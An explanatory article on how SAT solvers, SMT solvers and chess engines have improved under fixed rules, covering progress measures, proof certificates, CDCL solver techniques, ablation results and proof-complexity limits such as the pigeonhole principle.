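# Measured progress of SAT solvers, SMT solvers and game engines under unchanged rules

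## What stays fixed, what improves, and how improvement is measured

SAT solvers, SMT solvers and game engines are programs that search through very large numbers of possibilities. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas about numbers and other kinds of data, and a game engine looks for good moves in a game such as chess. Engineers use the solvers to verify hardware and software, and mathematicians have used them to settle open problems. All of these programs have improved a great deal over several decades, while the definition of a correct answer or a won game has hardly changed. Their progress can therefore help show how much more a system can do when it keeps its rules or logic and only gets better at searching.

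### Correct answers and legal games

SAT is short for satisfiability. A propositional formula consists of variables, each either true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Solvers take such formulas as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give an example with three variables and four clauses:

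1. x₁ or x₂ or x₃
2. not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃
3. not x₁ or x₂
4. x₂ or x₃

Guessing the value of one variable and following the consequences is quicker than trying all eight assignments of true and false to the three variables. Suppose x₁ is true. Clause 3 can then hold only if x₂ is true, and clause 2 can then hold only if x₃ is false. Clauses 1 and 4 already hold because x₂ is true, so the formula is satisfiable. If the guess had left some clause with no way to hold, the next step would have been to try x₁ false. Researchers call forced steps like those for x₂ and x₃ unit propagation, and solvers spend much of their time on them.

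Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments. With 300 variables there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe, and industrial formulas can have tens of thousands of variables, so a practical solver has to skip nearly all the assignments. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every formula would yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and this open question is called P versus NP.

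"Fixed semantics" means that what counts as a correct answer does not change between the versions being compared. This holds without qualification for SAT, because whether a formula has a satisfying assignment does not depend on the solver. The file format has not changed either. Fichte and colleagues trace it to a 1993 competition, and solvers still read it, which is a large part of why anyone can run old and new solvers on the same problems.

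SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. It extends SAT with fixed meanings for numbers, arrays, strings and the like. SMT-LIB (2026), an international initiative that maintains the common standard for SMT solvers, defines the problem as whether some model of a background theory makes a formula true. The background theory pins down the symbols, so that "<" in the theory of integers can only mean "less than". Take this formula about whole numbers:

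x > 3, and (x < 4 or x + y = 3)

The SAT solver inside an SMT solver treats this formula as "A and (B or C)", without interpreting the three statements. It may first set A and B to true. A separate arithmetic procedure rejects that assignment, because no whole number lies between 3 and 4, and adds the clause "not A or not B". The SAT solver must now make C true, and x = 4 with y = −1 satisfies the whole formula. If x could be any real number, the first assignment would have worked, with x = 3.5. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes this division of labour and calls the clauses that the arithmetic procedure adds theory lemmas.

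The semantics of SMT are fixed by convention, which people occasionally revise. SMT-LIB specifies its theories independently of any solver, and new releases of a given version of the standard make only conservative changes, apart from corrections of errors. One correction, in June 2011, affected the meaning of formulas by repairing the definition of a remainder operation on bit-vectors, the fixed-length strings of zeros and ones in which processors store numbers. SMT-LIB also adds theories, such as floating-point arithmetic in 2014, which let users ask new questions without changing the answers to old ones. These changes matter little for comparisons across years, but they make the rules of SMT slightly less constant than those of SAT.

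FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, sets how each piece moves and forbids any move that exposes the player's own king to attack. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that leaves the opponent no legal move. If the player to move has no legal move and their king is not under attack, the game is a draw.

For an engine, fixed semantics means that the legal moves and the rules for deciding the result stay the same. This guarantee is weaker than the one for solvers, whose answers can be wrong. The rules of a game determine who won but not which legal move was best, so an engine that plays legally can only be stronger or weaker than its opponent.

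### What can change

Four parts of a system can change between versions, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence comes from several changing at once.

Search is the order in which a program explores possibilities and how it skips some of them. A SAT solver picks the next variable to guess and decides when to abandon a line of guesses and start over. A chess engine decides which moves to examine deeply and which to drop. Changes to search do not alter the program's methods of reasoning or its knowledge.

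Derivation rules are the steps a solver may use to infer something new, and together they form its proof system. The basic rule in SAT is resolution, which combines two clauses that disagree on exactly one variable. For example, from "x or y" and "x or not y", it infers x. A stronger rule can allow a proof far shorter than any that a solver without the rule could find, however good its search, so a gain from new rules should not count as a gain from search.

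Knowledge learned from data is the third candidate for change. The main example is the learned evaluation function in game engines, which is fitted to large numbers of positions and estimates how good a position is. SAT researchers have also used machine learning to tune the choices their solvers make. Despite its name, clause learning, the technique behind most modern SAT solvers, belongs with search and derivation, because it derives new clauses from the formula being solved and uses no outside data.

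Finally, someone could change the axioms or rules, for instance by adding an assumption to a theory or altering how a game is scored. The new system would then be solving a different problem, and a higher score would no longer mean better performance on the old one. Fixed semantics excludes this case.

Faster hardware is a fifth source of improvement, and it lies outside the program altogether. The 2026 SAT Competition gives an idea of how hardware and software mix in practice. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group that took part, gives the number of problems that the winner of each track solved:

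| Track | Cores | Time limit per problem | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

The cloud track allowed 32 times as much processor time (cores multiplied by seconds) per problem as the main track, and its winner solved 25 more problems. But the main track had a different winning program from the other two tracks, and a parallel solver loses some of its time to coordination, so the table doesn't measure the effect of hardware alone. The sources of improvement within a program are also hard to tell apart. All three winning entries used a symmetry-breaking tool, Satsuma, alongside an ordinary solver. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that rule out assignments that mirror others, which is closer to a new derivation rule than to a better search order. Researchers have to run experiments designed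 to separate these sources of improvement.

### Measures of progress

The simplest measure is the number of problems a solver finishes within a time limit. SMT-COMP (2026), the annual competition for SMT solvers, chooses its winners by a weighted version of this count. Speed within the limit doesn't affect the count, so an answer after one second counts the same as one just before the deadline. The count also has a ceiling, since a solver that already finishes 390 of 400 problems can gain at most ten more, however much it improves.

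PAR-2 takes speed into account. It is the average running time over all problems, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit, and lower is better. The 2026 rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* use it to rank solvers, with a limit of 5,000 seconds in the main track. Suppose a solver needs 100 seconds for one problem and 1,000 seconds for another, and fails on a third. The failure counts as 10,000 seconds, so the PAR-2 score is (100 + 1,000 + 10,000) / 3 = 3,700 seconds. (The competition's own definition adds the times up without dividing, which gives the same ranking when every solver faces the same problems.)

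The factor of two is a convention, and the failed problem gets the same penalty whether it would have taken 5,001 seconds or far longer. PAR-2 can also rank solvers differently from a count of solved problems. A rival that solved all three problems in 4,900 seconds each would have a PAR-2 score of 4,900 and would rank below the solver that failed on one. In real competitions, the two measures often give the same ranking. In the parallel track of the 2025 SAT Competition, where the limit was 1,000 seconds, the winner solved 337 problems with a PAR-2 score of 394.56, and the runner-up solved 334 with a score of 406.87.

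Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. For a single problem that both programs solve, it is hard to argue with. Trouble starts when one program fails. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey that set out to learn what past progress suggests about self-improving AI, reproduces a table in which a 1996 solver gave up on one problem after 1,800 seconds and a later solver finished it in 17.47. The speedup is at least 103, and nobody can say how much more. (It is also unclear whether both ran on the same hardware.)

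The average speedup over many problems also depends on how it is calculated. If solving time drops from 1 second to 0.1 on one problem and from 1,000 seconds to 900 on another, total time falls from 1,001 seconds to about 900, a speedup of 1.1. Counting each problem equally and averaging the fraction of the old time that remains gives one half, a speedup of 2. The geometric mean of the two speedups is about 3.3. All three figures are correct. Grace preferred to weight problems equally because the difficulty of competition problems spans about six orders of magnitude, and the slowest few would otherwise determine the result. She also warns that problems picked afterwards to illustrate progress tend to show more of it than problems chosen in advance.

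Games need a different kind of measure, since there is no list of correct answers to count. Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, convert a difference in strength into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 70 points gives an expected score of 0.60, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. FIDE's (2023) table for human players gives the same two values, although it departs slightly from the formula at larger gaps. An expected score of 0.60 could mean six wins and four losses in ten games, or two wins and eight draws. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a list would not change them. Ratings from two lists are therefore not comparable if the players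 on one never met those on the other, and a rise of 100 points does not show how far an engine remains from perfect play.

The choice of measure also decides whether progress seems to speed up or slow down. Grace makes the point with chess, and a small calculation shows it. Suppose an engine's speed doubles again and again. She cites an estimate that searching one level deeper takes a sixfold increase in speed, and a rule of thumb from chess forums that a doubling of processor speed is worth 60 Elo points. Taking both as constant gives the following:

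| Doublings of speed | Positions examined (start = 1) | Extra levels of depth | Elo gain | Expected score against the original engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60 | 59% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 120 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 | 180 | 74% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 | 240 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.9 | 300 | 85% |

If the doublings arrive at regular intervals, the same series of improvements shows accelerating progress in positions examined and steady progress in depth and Elo. Progress slows when measured by the score against the original engine, which rises by nine percentage points for the first doubling but only five for the fifth. The assumption of a constant 60 Elo points per doubling is generous, since older experiments that Grace reports found that each extra level of depth added fewer points once engines passed a rating of about 2,000. A claim that solvers or engines are improving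 ever faster, or have hit diminishing returns, is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

### Certificates

These measures mean little if the answers are wrong. A solver that immediately printed "unsatisfiable" for every formula would be extremely fast. Competitions and users guard against wrong answers with certificates, which are pieces of evidence that a small separate program can check.

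When the answer is "satisfiable", the certificate is the satisfying assignment. The checker confirms that the assignment makes at least one alternative in each clause true. This takes four checks for the three-variable formula above, and a single pass through the file even for millions of clauses.

An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check, because there is no assignment to show. In the early competitions, as Fichte and colleagues recount, organisers could do little more than compare solvers with one another. If one solver claimed that a formula had no solution, the claim could be proved wrong by another solver producing a valid solution, but otherwise nobody could tell whether it was right. The PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), which covers a related class of problems, still describes "unsatisfiable" answers in some of the competition's results as unreliable.

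The remedy is to make the solver write down a proof. Philipp gives an example small enough to follow in full. It starts from four clauses that cannot all hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof has two steps, each with a hint that lists the clauses to use, in order. Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. To check it, the checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails, so x must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be satisfied, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails. Since the empty clause follows from the original four clauses, no assignment satisfies all four.

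The checker only follows the hints, so it can be a small program, simple enough to be proved correct mathematically. The solver may have searched for hours to find the proof, but none of that search needs to be trustworthy. Tools that process the proof before it reaches the checker don't need to be trustworthy either. Solvers usually write proofs in a format called DRAT, which omits the hints and is easier to produce. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes a pipeline in which a fast, untrusted program adds the hints and a certified checker then validates the result against the original formula. If the fast program makes a mistake, either the checker rejects the proof or the mistake does no harm. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that, for at least one leading solver, checking now takes less time than solving. Programs can also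 check proofs too large for any person to check, such as the proof of more than 200 terabytes that settled a problem about Pythagorean triples.

Distrust of solvers is justified. Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in z3, a widely used SMT solver, and in three other solvers, along with errors in three proof checkers, including the standard tool drat-trim. Because a faulty checker can accept a wrong certificate, the SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) provides for formally verified checkers. Verified checking is less advanced for SMT. An SMT certificate also has to justify the arithmetic and all the rewriting a solver does before it starts, and according to Philipp the earlier checkers were either unverified or covered only part of this work.

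Certificates make fixed semantics enforceable in a competition. Under the rules in *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024), a solver that produced an incorrect assignment or proof faced disqualification, and a problem counted as unsolved if the proof checker ran out of time. Developers may otherwise change the search however they like. In 2026 the SAT Competition opened sub-tracks for solvers that AI systems had written or tuned, with the same limits and certificate requirements as for human-written entries in each track. Developers have less freedom with derivation rules, because a new rule is useful in the main track only if the proof format can express it. Solvers that use techniques no certificate yet covers enter a separate experimental track, where they win an award only if they outperform one of the main track's top three.

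## How a SAT solver gets faster without changing its answers

Nearly every solver in the SAT competitions descends from a method that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962. That method answers every formula correctly if given enough time. Later techniques give the same answers faster, either by skipping more assignments or by reducing the time each step takes.

### Backtracking and its repeated conflicts

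The 1962 method is called DPLL, with the P for Hilary Putnam, who had worked with Davis on an earlier version. It alternates between guessing a variable's value (branching) and unit propagation until every variable has a value or some clause can no longer be satisfied (a conflict). After a conflict, the solver returns to the most recent guess for which it has tried only one value, undoes everything after it and tries the other value. If no such guess remains, the formula is unsatisfiable.

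This is chronological backtracking, and a small unsatisfiable formula shows its weakness:

1. not a or x or y
2. not a or x or not y
3. not a or not x or y
4. not a or not x or not y
5. a or x
6. a or not x
7. b or c
8. not b or not c

Clauses 1 to 4 make it impossible for a to be true, and clauses 5 and 6 make it impossible for a to be false. Clauses 7 and 8 only require b and c to differ, which has nothing to do with the contradiction, but a solver has no way of knowing that at the start. Suppose it guesses a, then b, then x, and tries true before false. DPLL then runs into five conflicts:

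| Conflict | Values tried | Values forced | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a true, b true, x true | c false, y true | 4 |
| 2 | a true, b true, x false | c false, y true | 2 |
| 3 | a true, b false, x true | c true, y true | 4 |
| 4 | a true, b false, x false | c true, y true | 2 |
| 5 | a false | x true | 6 |

Conflicts 3 and 4 repeat conflicts 1 and 2 with different values for b and c. This waste grows quickly. If DPLL guessed ten unrelated pairs like b and c between a and x, it would hit 2,049 conflicts, and with twenty pairs it would hit more than two million. Fichte and colleagues show the same waste in a larger formula.

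### Learning from a conflict

In 1996, a solver called GRASP introduced the remedy, which researchers now call conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver uses an implication graph to record why each variable has its value. The graph has an arrow from each value to the values it helped to force. At conflict 1 in the table, arrows run from a and x to y (because of clause 3), and from a, x and y to the conflict (because of clause 4). No arrow leads to the conflict from b or c.

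The solver reads the graph backwards from the conflict. Clause 4 failed partly because y was true, and clause 3 forced y to be true, so the solver combines the two clauses by resolution. The variable y drops out and leaves a new clause:

9. not a or not x

The learned clause also determines how far to go back. The solver guessed a first, b second and x third, and clause 9 doesn't mention b, so the solver jumps back over b and keeps only the guess about a. Clause 9 now forces x to be false without any guess. Clause 1 forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. Combining clauses 2, 1 and 9 gives another new clause:

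10. not a

The solver returns to the start and sets a to false permanently. Clause 5 then forces x to be true, which makes clause 6 fail. No guess is left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable. CDCL needed three conflicts where DPLL needed five, and CDCL would still need only three with twenty pairs like b and c.

Clauses 9 and 10 follow from the original formula, so adding them cannot change the answer. Unlike DPLL, CDCL can reuse clauses it has derived, which means it can find shorter proofs, so its gains don't come only from exploring possibilities in a better order.

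### Cheaper propagation and better guesses

Chaff, a solver from 2001, kept GRASP's learning scheme and rebuilt most of the rest. In *Chaff*, Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues started from the observation that most solvers spent over 90 per cent of their running time on unit propagation. The obvious method keeps a counter for each clause and updates it whenever one of the clause's alternatives becomes false. Most of these updates are useless, because a clause with five alternatives forces nothing until four are false.

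Chaff instead watches only two alternatives in each clause, neither of them false. Take the clause "p or q or r or s or t", with the solver watching p and q. If r and s become false, the solver does not visit the clause. If p becomes false, it looks for another alternative that is not false, finds t, and watches t in place of p. If q then becomes false too, no replacement is left, so t must be true. When the solver backtracks, it can keep watching the same two alternatives, whereas counters would need correcting.

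Watched literals (a literal is a variable or its negation) find the same forced values as the counters but access memory less often. According to Moskewicz and colleagues, memory access was the main bottleneck in most solvers. The gain from faster propagation has a limit. On some difficult problems, propagation still took about 80 per cent of Chaff's time, and branching and conflict analysis about 10 per cent each. Even if propagation had taken no time, such a run would have been only about five times faster. Avoiding repeated conflicts has no such fixed limit, as the pairs in the example show.

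Chaff's other main contribution was a rule for choosing the next variable, known as VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum). Each literal has a counter, which goes up by one whenever the solver adds a clause that contains it. The solver picks the unassigned literal with the highest count. It periodically divides all the counters by a constant, so that recent conflicts count more than old ones. A popular older rule, DLIS, chose the literal that appeared most often in clauses not yet satisfied, so the solver had to update its counts after every assignment. VSIDS changes the order of search, and each decision takes less computation because the

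 counters are updated only when there is a conflict.

Moskewicz and colleagues credit VSIDS with a tenfold improvement on their hardest problems, with no loss on easier ones. On large problems, Chaff was as much as ten to a hundred times faster than the best public solvers of the time. It solved all 100 problems in one microprocessor verification set within 100 seconds each. An older solver, SATO, failed on 32 of the first 41, and the experimenters stopped running it.

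### Restarts, saved values and forgotten clauses

A solver makes its first guesses before it has learned anything, and a bad one can trap it for a very long time. The standard remedy is to restart, which means undoing all guesses and beginning again. *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers* (Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva, 2011) traces this remedy to a 1998 experiment by Carla Gomes and colleagues, which found that running times vary wildly, with some chance of a run that takes exponentially longer than any before it. Chaff keeps its learned clauses and VSIDS counters when it restarts, so the next attempt takes a different path. MiniSat, a small solver that many later ones build on, restarts after 100 conflicts, then after another 100, then 200, 100, 100, 200, 400 and so on, following the Luby sequence.

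How much restarts help is unclear. Moskewicz and colleagues reported that Chaff could often do about as well with restarts switched off. But *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) proves that restarts make a CDCL solver with VSIDS exponentially faster on one class of unsatisfiable formulas. The proof assumes that the solver resets its counters to zero at each restart, which Chaff does not do, and a result for one class of formulas is little evidence about typical industrial ones.

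Restarts and long jumps back also discard useful work. In the example, the solver had already found values for b and c that satisfied clauses 7 and 8 when it jumped back over them. Phase saving, which the solver RSat introduced, stores the last value each variable had. When the branching rule picks b again, the solver tries the old value first, so it can redo a part of the problem it has already dealt with in very little work.

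Learned clauses also pile up, taking memory and slowing propagation, so solvers delete most of them. Chaff deleted a clause when more than a set number of its literals, typically 100 to 200, had lost their values. Glucose, a solver released in 2009, scores each clause for quality when it is learned. The score, called literal block distance (LBD), is the number of different guesses under which the clause's variables received their values. Clause 9 in the example has a score of 2, because a received its value at the first guess and x at the third. Lower scores are better, because a clause that depends on few guesses is likely to force a value again soon. Chowdhury, Müller and You (2019) report in *Characterization of Glue Variables in CDCL SAT Solving* that modern solvers never delete clauses with a score of 2. These are called glue clauses, and Glucose is named after them, according to Simon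 (2009), one of its developers.

Glucose uses the same score to time its restarts. It restarts when recent clauses have scored worse than the average for the run. Most solvers have since replaced the Luby sequence with restarts like these, and *AutoSAT* (2024) describes them as practically a requirement for winning the SAT Competition.

A solver that both forgets clauses and restarts can loop forever, relearning and forgetting the same clauses. By default, Chaff prevents this by lengthening the gap between restarts as the run goes on. Without some measure like this, a solver might never finish, though any answer it did give would still be correct.

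### Making the formula smaller

A solver can also rewrite the formula before it starts to search. The most effective method of this kind, in the judgement of Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, is bounded variable elimination. It removes a variable by resolving every clause that contains it with every clause that contains its negation. Eén and Biere, in *Effective Preprocessing in SAT through Variable and Clause Elimination*, work through an example along these lines:

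1. x or c
2. x or d
3. x or not a or not b
4. not x or a
5. not x or b
6. not x or e or f

To eliminate x, the solver pairs each of clauses 1 to 3 with each of clauses 4 to 6, which gives nine results. Two of them, from pairing clause 3 with 4 and with 5, contain a variable along with its negation. They always hold, so the solver drops them. Seven clauses remain:

- c or a
- c or b
- d or a
- d or b
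- not a or not b or e or f
- c or e or f
- d or e or f

This elimination would replace the original six clauses with seven. "Bounded" means that the solver rejects an elimination that adds too many clauses, and Eén and Biere's rule would reject this one because it requires the number to fall. But clauses 3, 4 and 5 together define x as true exactly when a and b are both true, a kind of definition that is common in formulas that describe circuits. Because of this definition, the first five clauses on the new list imply the last two. The solver can leave those two out and end up with five clauses instead of six, and one fewer variable.

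The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, it uses the deleted clauses to work out a value for x. Every step is an ordinary resolution or the removal of a clause, so the solver can still write a proof. Eén and Biere count clauses because propagation time is roughly proportional to their number, so elimination is partly a way to reduce memory traffic. Their program, SatELite, was fast enough for routine use. It skipped variables that occurred more than ten times unnegated and more than ten times negated, and it compared 64-bit summaries of clauses before comparing the clauses themselves. Combined with MiniSat, it won all three industrial categories of the 2005 SAT competition.

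From about 2009, solvers also began to simplify during the search, when learned clauses have opened up new possibilities. This is called inprocessing. One example is vivification, which tries to shorten clauses. Given the clause "p or q or r", the solver temporarily makes p and q false and propagates. If that alone leads to a conflict, "p or q" must hold and can replace the longer clause. According to *Clause Vivification by Unit Propagation in CDCL SAT Solvers* (2018), no prize-winning CDCL solver in the 2016 competition appears to have shortened learned clauses in this way. In the 2018 competition, the best 13 solvers in the main track all did.

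The newest methods look for larger structures. *CaDiCaL 3.0* (Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) describes one that finds pieces of a circuit in the list of clauses. If two pieces compute the same function of the same inputs, their outputs must be equal, so the solver merges the two output variables. Version 3.0 of the solver CaDiCaL solved 326 of the 400 problems in the 2025 SAT Competition, with 5,000 seconds for each, and version 2.0 solved 307. Of the 19 additional problems, 17 were unsatisfiable. The difference is not due to better search alone, because the new version also had bounded variable addition, which introduces new variables and goes beyond resolution.

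### Two modes and a random walk

Staying near a promising assignment and restarting rarely helps a solver find a satisfying assignment, while restarting often and collecting useful clauses helps it prove that none exists. Whether a formula is satisfiable isn't known in advance, so many solvers since 2016 have alternated between a "stable" mode for satisfiable formulas and a "focused" mode for unsatisfiable ones. Pollitt and colleagues credit the idea to Chanseok Oh.

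CaDiCaL 2.0 had trouble dividing time fairly between the modes because it measured effort by the number of conflicts, and a conflict can take far longer in one mode than in the other. Version 3.0 adopted the measure used by Kissat, a faster sister program with fewer features. This measure estimates how many cache lines the solver has fetched (a cache line is the small block of memory that a processor loads at once), and it divided the time more evenly. The estimate also accounts for how the solver stores its data. Clauses with only two alternatives sit next to each other in memory, so reading them in sequence takes almost no time, while long clauses are scattered.

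Unlike CDCL, local search starts with a value for every variable and flips one at a time, trying to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. It cannot prove a formula unsatisfiable, but it was already successful on some satisfiable ones in the 1990s. Recent solvers run it for short periods and use the assignment it reaches as their new saved values. In 2019, CaDiCaL introduced target phases, which steer the search back towards the largest conflict-free assignment found so far. Both techniques only change which value the solver tries first, so they are search in the strictest sense.

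### Switching components off

An ablation study removes one component from a program and measures the loss in performance. Katebi and colleagues did this for MiniSat with 1,000 problems from 12 areas of application, including hardware verification, planning and cryptanalysis. They shuffled the variables and clauses of each problem in ten different ways to average out luck, so they ran each configuration of the solver 10,000 times, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run.

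| Feature removed | Replacement | Runs solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9,068 | – |
| Restarts | One uninterrupted search | 8,653 | 415 |
| Watched literals | Counters | 8,409 | 659 |
| VSIDS | DLIS | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| Clause learning | Chronological backtracking | 4,837 | 4,231 |

Watched literals are the only one of the four features that solely reduces memory traffic. Removing them hurt performance far less than removing clause learning or VSIDS, which suggests that most of the gain up to 2011 came from doing less work, and a smaller part from doing the same work faster.

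The size of the gap is less certain. The version without clause learning still had to analyse every conflict, because VSIDS needs the result, and then discarded the new clause. It apparently also kept restarting, with no learned clauses to carry over. Both handicaps probably exaggerate the value of learning. The choice of problems favours learning too, since Katebi and colleagues gave more weight to areas where SAT solvers had recently been successful, and those solvers used CDCL.

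The number of runs gained from VSIDS depends on what replaces it. The solver solved 7,325 runs when it picked variables completely at random, more than it did with DLIS. VSIDS therefore added 1,743 runs over random choice, compared with 2,136 over DLIS. Yet the solver also solved 477 runs with DLIS that it did not solve with random choice, and Katebi and colleagues had no explanation for this mixed result.

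Results also varied widely between areas. Without clause learning, MiniSat still solved 965 of 1,000 runs on circuit testing, but on bioinformatics it fell from 150 to 19 out of 300. With restarts, it solved 303 more runs on satisfiable problems and 112 more on unsatisfiable ones, but fewer on term-rewriting problems (420, against 446 without restarts). The smaller refinements mattered less. MiniSat solved 150 fewer runs overall without phase saving, and 71 fewer when it left redundant literals in learned clauses.

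Later ablations have tested finer changes on stronger solvers. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) proposes a two-stage method for deciding which learned clauses to keep, based on where a clause came from and how the solver has used it since. The experiment used problems about complex arithmetic circuits, the kind the method was designed for:

| Stages active | Kissat: solved | Kissat: PAR-2 | MiniSat: solved | MiniSat: PAR-2 |
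|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 1,724 | 29 | 12,178 |
| First only | 56 | 2,886 | 22 | 13,647 |
| Second only | 53 | 4,003 | 21 | 14,123 |

Both solvers did best with the two stages together. Removing either stage changed the number of problems Kissat solved only slightly, but its average time in PAR-2 rose by two thirds without the second stage and more than doubled without the first.

The pattern is not always this clear. *Life span of SAT techniques* (2024) examined four simplification techniques in CaDiCaL, including vivification and a looser bound on variable elimination, on competition problems from 2009 to 2022. The experiments enabled each technique by itself and disabled each by itself. They tested three hypotheses and confirmed none of them: that disabling a technique always worsens performance, that techniques stop being useful after some years, and that one technique can replace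 another.

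## What theory says better search can and cannot gain

An ablation measures what one technique adds on one set of problems. Proof complexity studies how long proofs have to be, and the limits it establishes apply to every solver of a given kind, including ones not yet written. For CDCL, the limit comes from the rule it uses to derive new clauses.

### CDCL as a search for resolution proofs

That rule is resolution. In its general form, it infers "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x", where C and D stand for any lists of alternatives.

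A resolution proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is a list of clauses ending in the empty clause. Each clause either belongs to the formula or follows from two earlier clauses by the resolution rule. The proof's length is the number of clauses in the list.

A CDCL solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has produced a resolution proof, because it gets each learned clause by resolving earlier ones. The proof is not much longer than the run, so the run cannot be much shorter than the shortest resolution proof, whichever variables the solver picks and whenever it restarts.

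Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved a converse in 2009. For any resolution proof, there is a series of guesses and restarts that leads a CDCL solver to the empty clause in a polynomial number of steps. This means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the combined size of the formula and the proof. The solver has to restart often and keep the clauses it learns. DPLL cannot reuse clauses, and for some formulas its proofs are exponentially longer.

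Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche showed that good guesses exist, but not how to find them. Albert Atserias, Johannes Fichte and Marc Thurley studied a solver that guesses at random and restarts often. If a formula with n variables has a resolution proof whose clauses each have at most k alternatives, this solver very probably finishes within about n^(2k+2) conflicts. With 100 variables and k = 3, that bound is 10^16, far too weak to explain how fast real solvers are. It does show that random guessing avoids exponential time when a proof with short clauses exists.

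Finding a short proof is hard in general. Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a resolution proof at most polynomially longer than the shortest one. Marc Vinyals constructed formulas that have short resolution proofs but take CDCL exponential time with several common branching rules, including some versions of VSIDS. Better search can still gain a lot on formulas like these.

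### Pigeons and holes

Better search gains nothing where every resolution proof is long. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes without sharing. Let p12 mean that pigeon 1 sits in hole 2, and so on. For three pigeons and two holes, the formula has nine clauses:

- p11 or p12
- p21 or p22
- p31 or p32
- not p11 or not p21
- not p11 or not p31
- not p21 or not p31
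- not p12 or not p22
- not p12 or not p32
- not p22 or not p32

The first three clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and the other six keep any two pigeons from sharing one. The version with 11 pigeons and ten holes has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards.

A person can see the contradiction in a pigeonhole formula by counting, but resolution has no short way to express that argument. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. A CDCL solver confined to resolution therefore needs exponential time on these formulas, even with a perfect branching rule. Faster hardware doesn't help much, since each doubling of speed adds only a fixed number of holes to the largest formula the solver can refute in a given time.

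Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas with three alternatives per clause, and enough clauses per variable to make them unsatisfiable, almost always require resolution proofs whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Pigeonhole formulas have short proofs in extended resolution, which Grigori Tseitin introduced in the 1960s. It adds one rule to resolution, which lets a proof define a new variable as an abbreviation. To define x as "a and b", the proof adds three clauses: "not x or a", "not x or b" and "x or not a or not b". Because x is new, these clauses cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

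Stephen Cook used this rule in 1976 to give short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. His idea is to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. Suppose the last pigeon and the last hole disappear, and any pigeon that sat in the last hole moves to the place that the last pigeon left. For three pigeons and two holes, two new variables describe the situation after the move:

- q1 means: p11, or both p12 and p31
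- q2 means: p21, or both p22 and p31

Pigeon 1 started in hole 1 or hole 2. If it was in hole 1, q1 is true. If it was in hole 2, pigeon 3 could not be there too and must have been in hole 1, so q1 is true again. The same reasoning makes q2 true. But q1 and q2 can be true together in only four ways, and each is a contradiction because it puts two pigeons in one hole in the original arrangement.

With more pigeons, each round reduces the problem to a smaller pigeonhole problem, until two pigeons remain for one hole. The proof for n holes has on the order of n^4 clauses. Doubling the number of holes therefore makes it about 16 times as long, whereas doubling the exponent in a bound like Haken's squares the bound.

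Extended resolution strengthens the proof system without changing the semantics. A solver can define a new variable from any combination of old ones, but most of these definitions are useless, and the rule does not specify which to try. A stronger proof system makes short proofs possible but can make the search for them harder. It is also doubtful that extended resolution has a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula, because then the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

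### Stronger rules in working solvers

Bounded variable addition is a practical way to choose definitions. Biere and colleagues illustrate it with six clauses:

- a or d
- a or e
- b or d
- b or e
- c or d
- c or e

Together they require that a, b and c are all true or that d and e are both true. A new variable x can record which, and five clauses are then enough:

- not x or a
- not x or b
- not x or c
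- x or d
- x or e

If x is true, the first three clauses force a, b and c to be true. If x is false, the last two force d and e to be true. Eliminating x by resolution restores the original six clauses, so the technique is the reverse of bounded variable elimination. Biere and colleagues classify it as a form of extended resolution.

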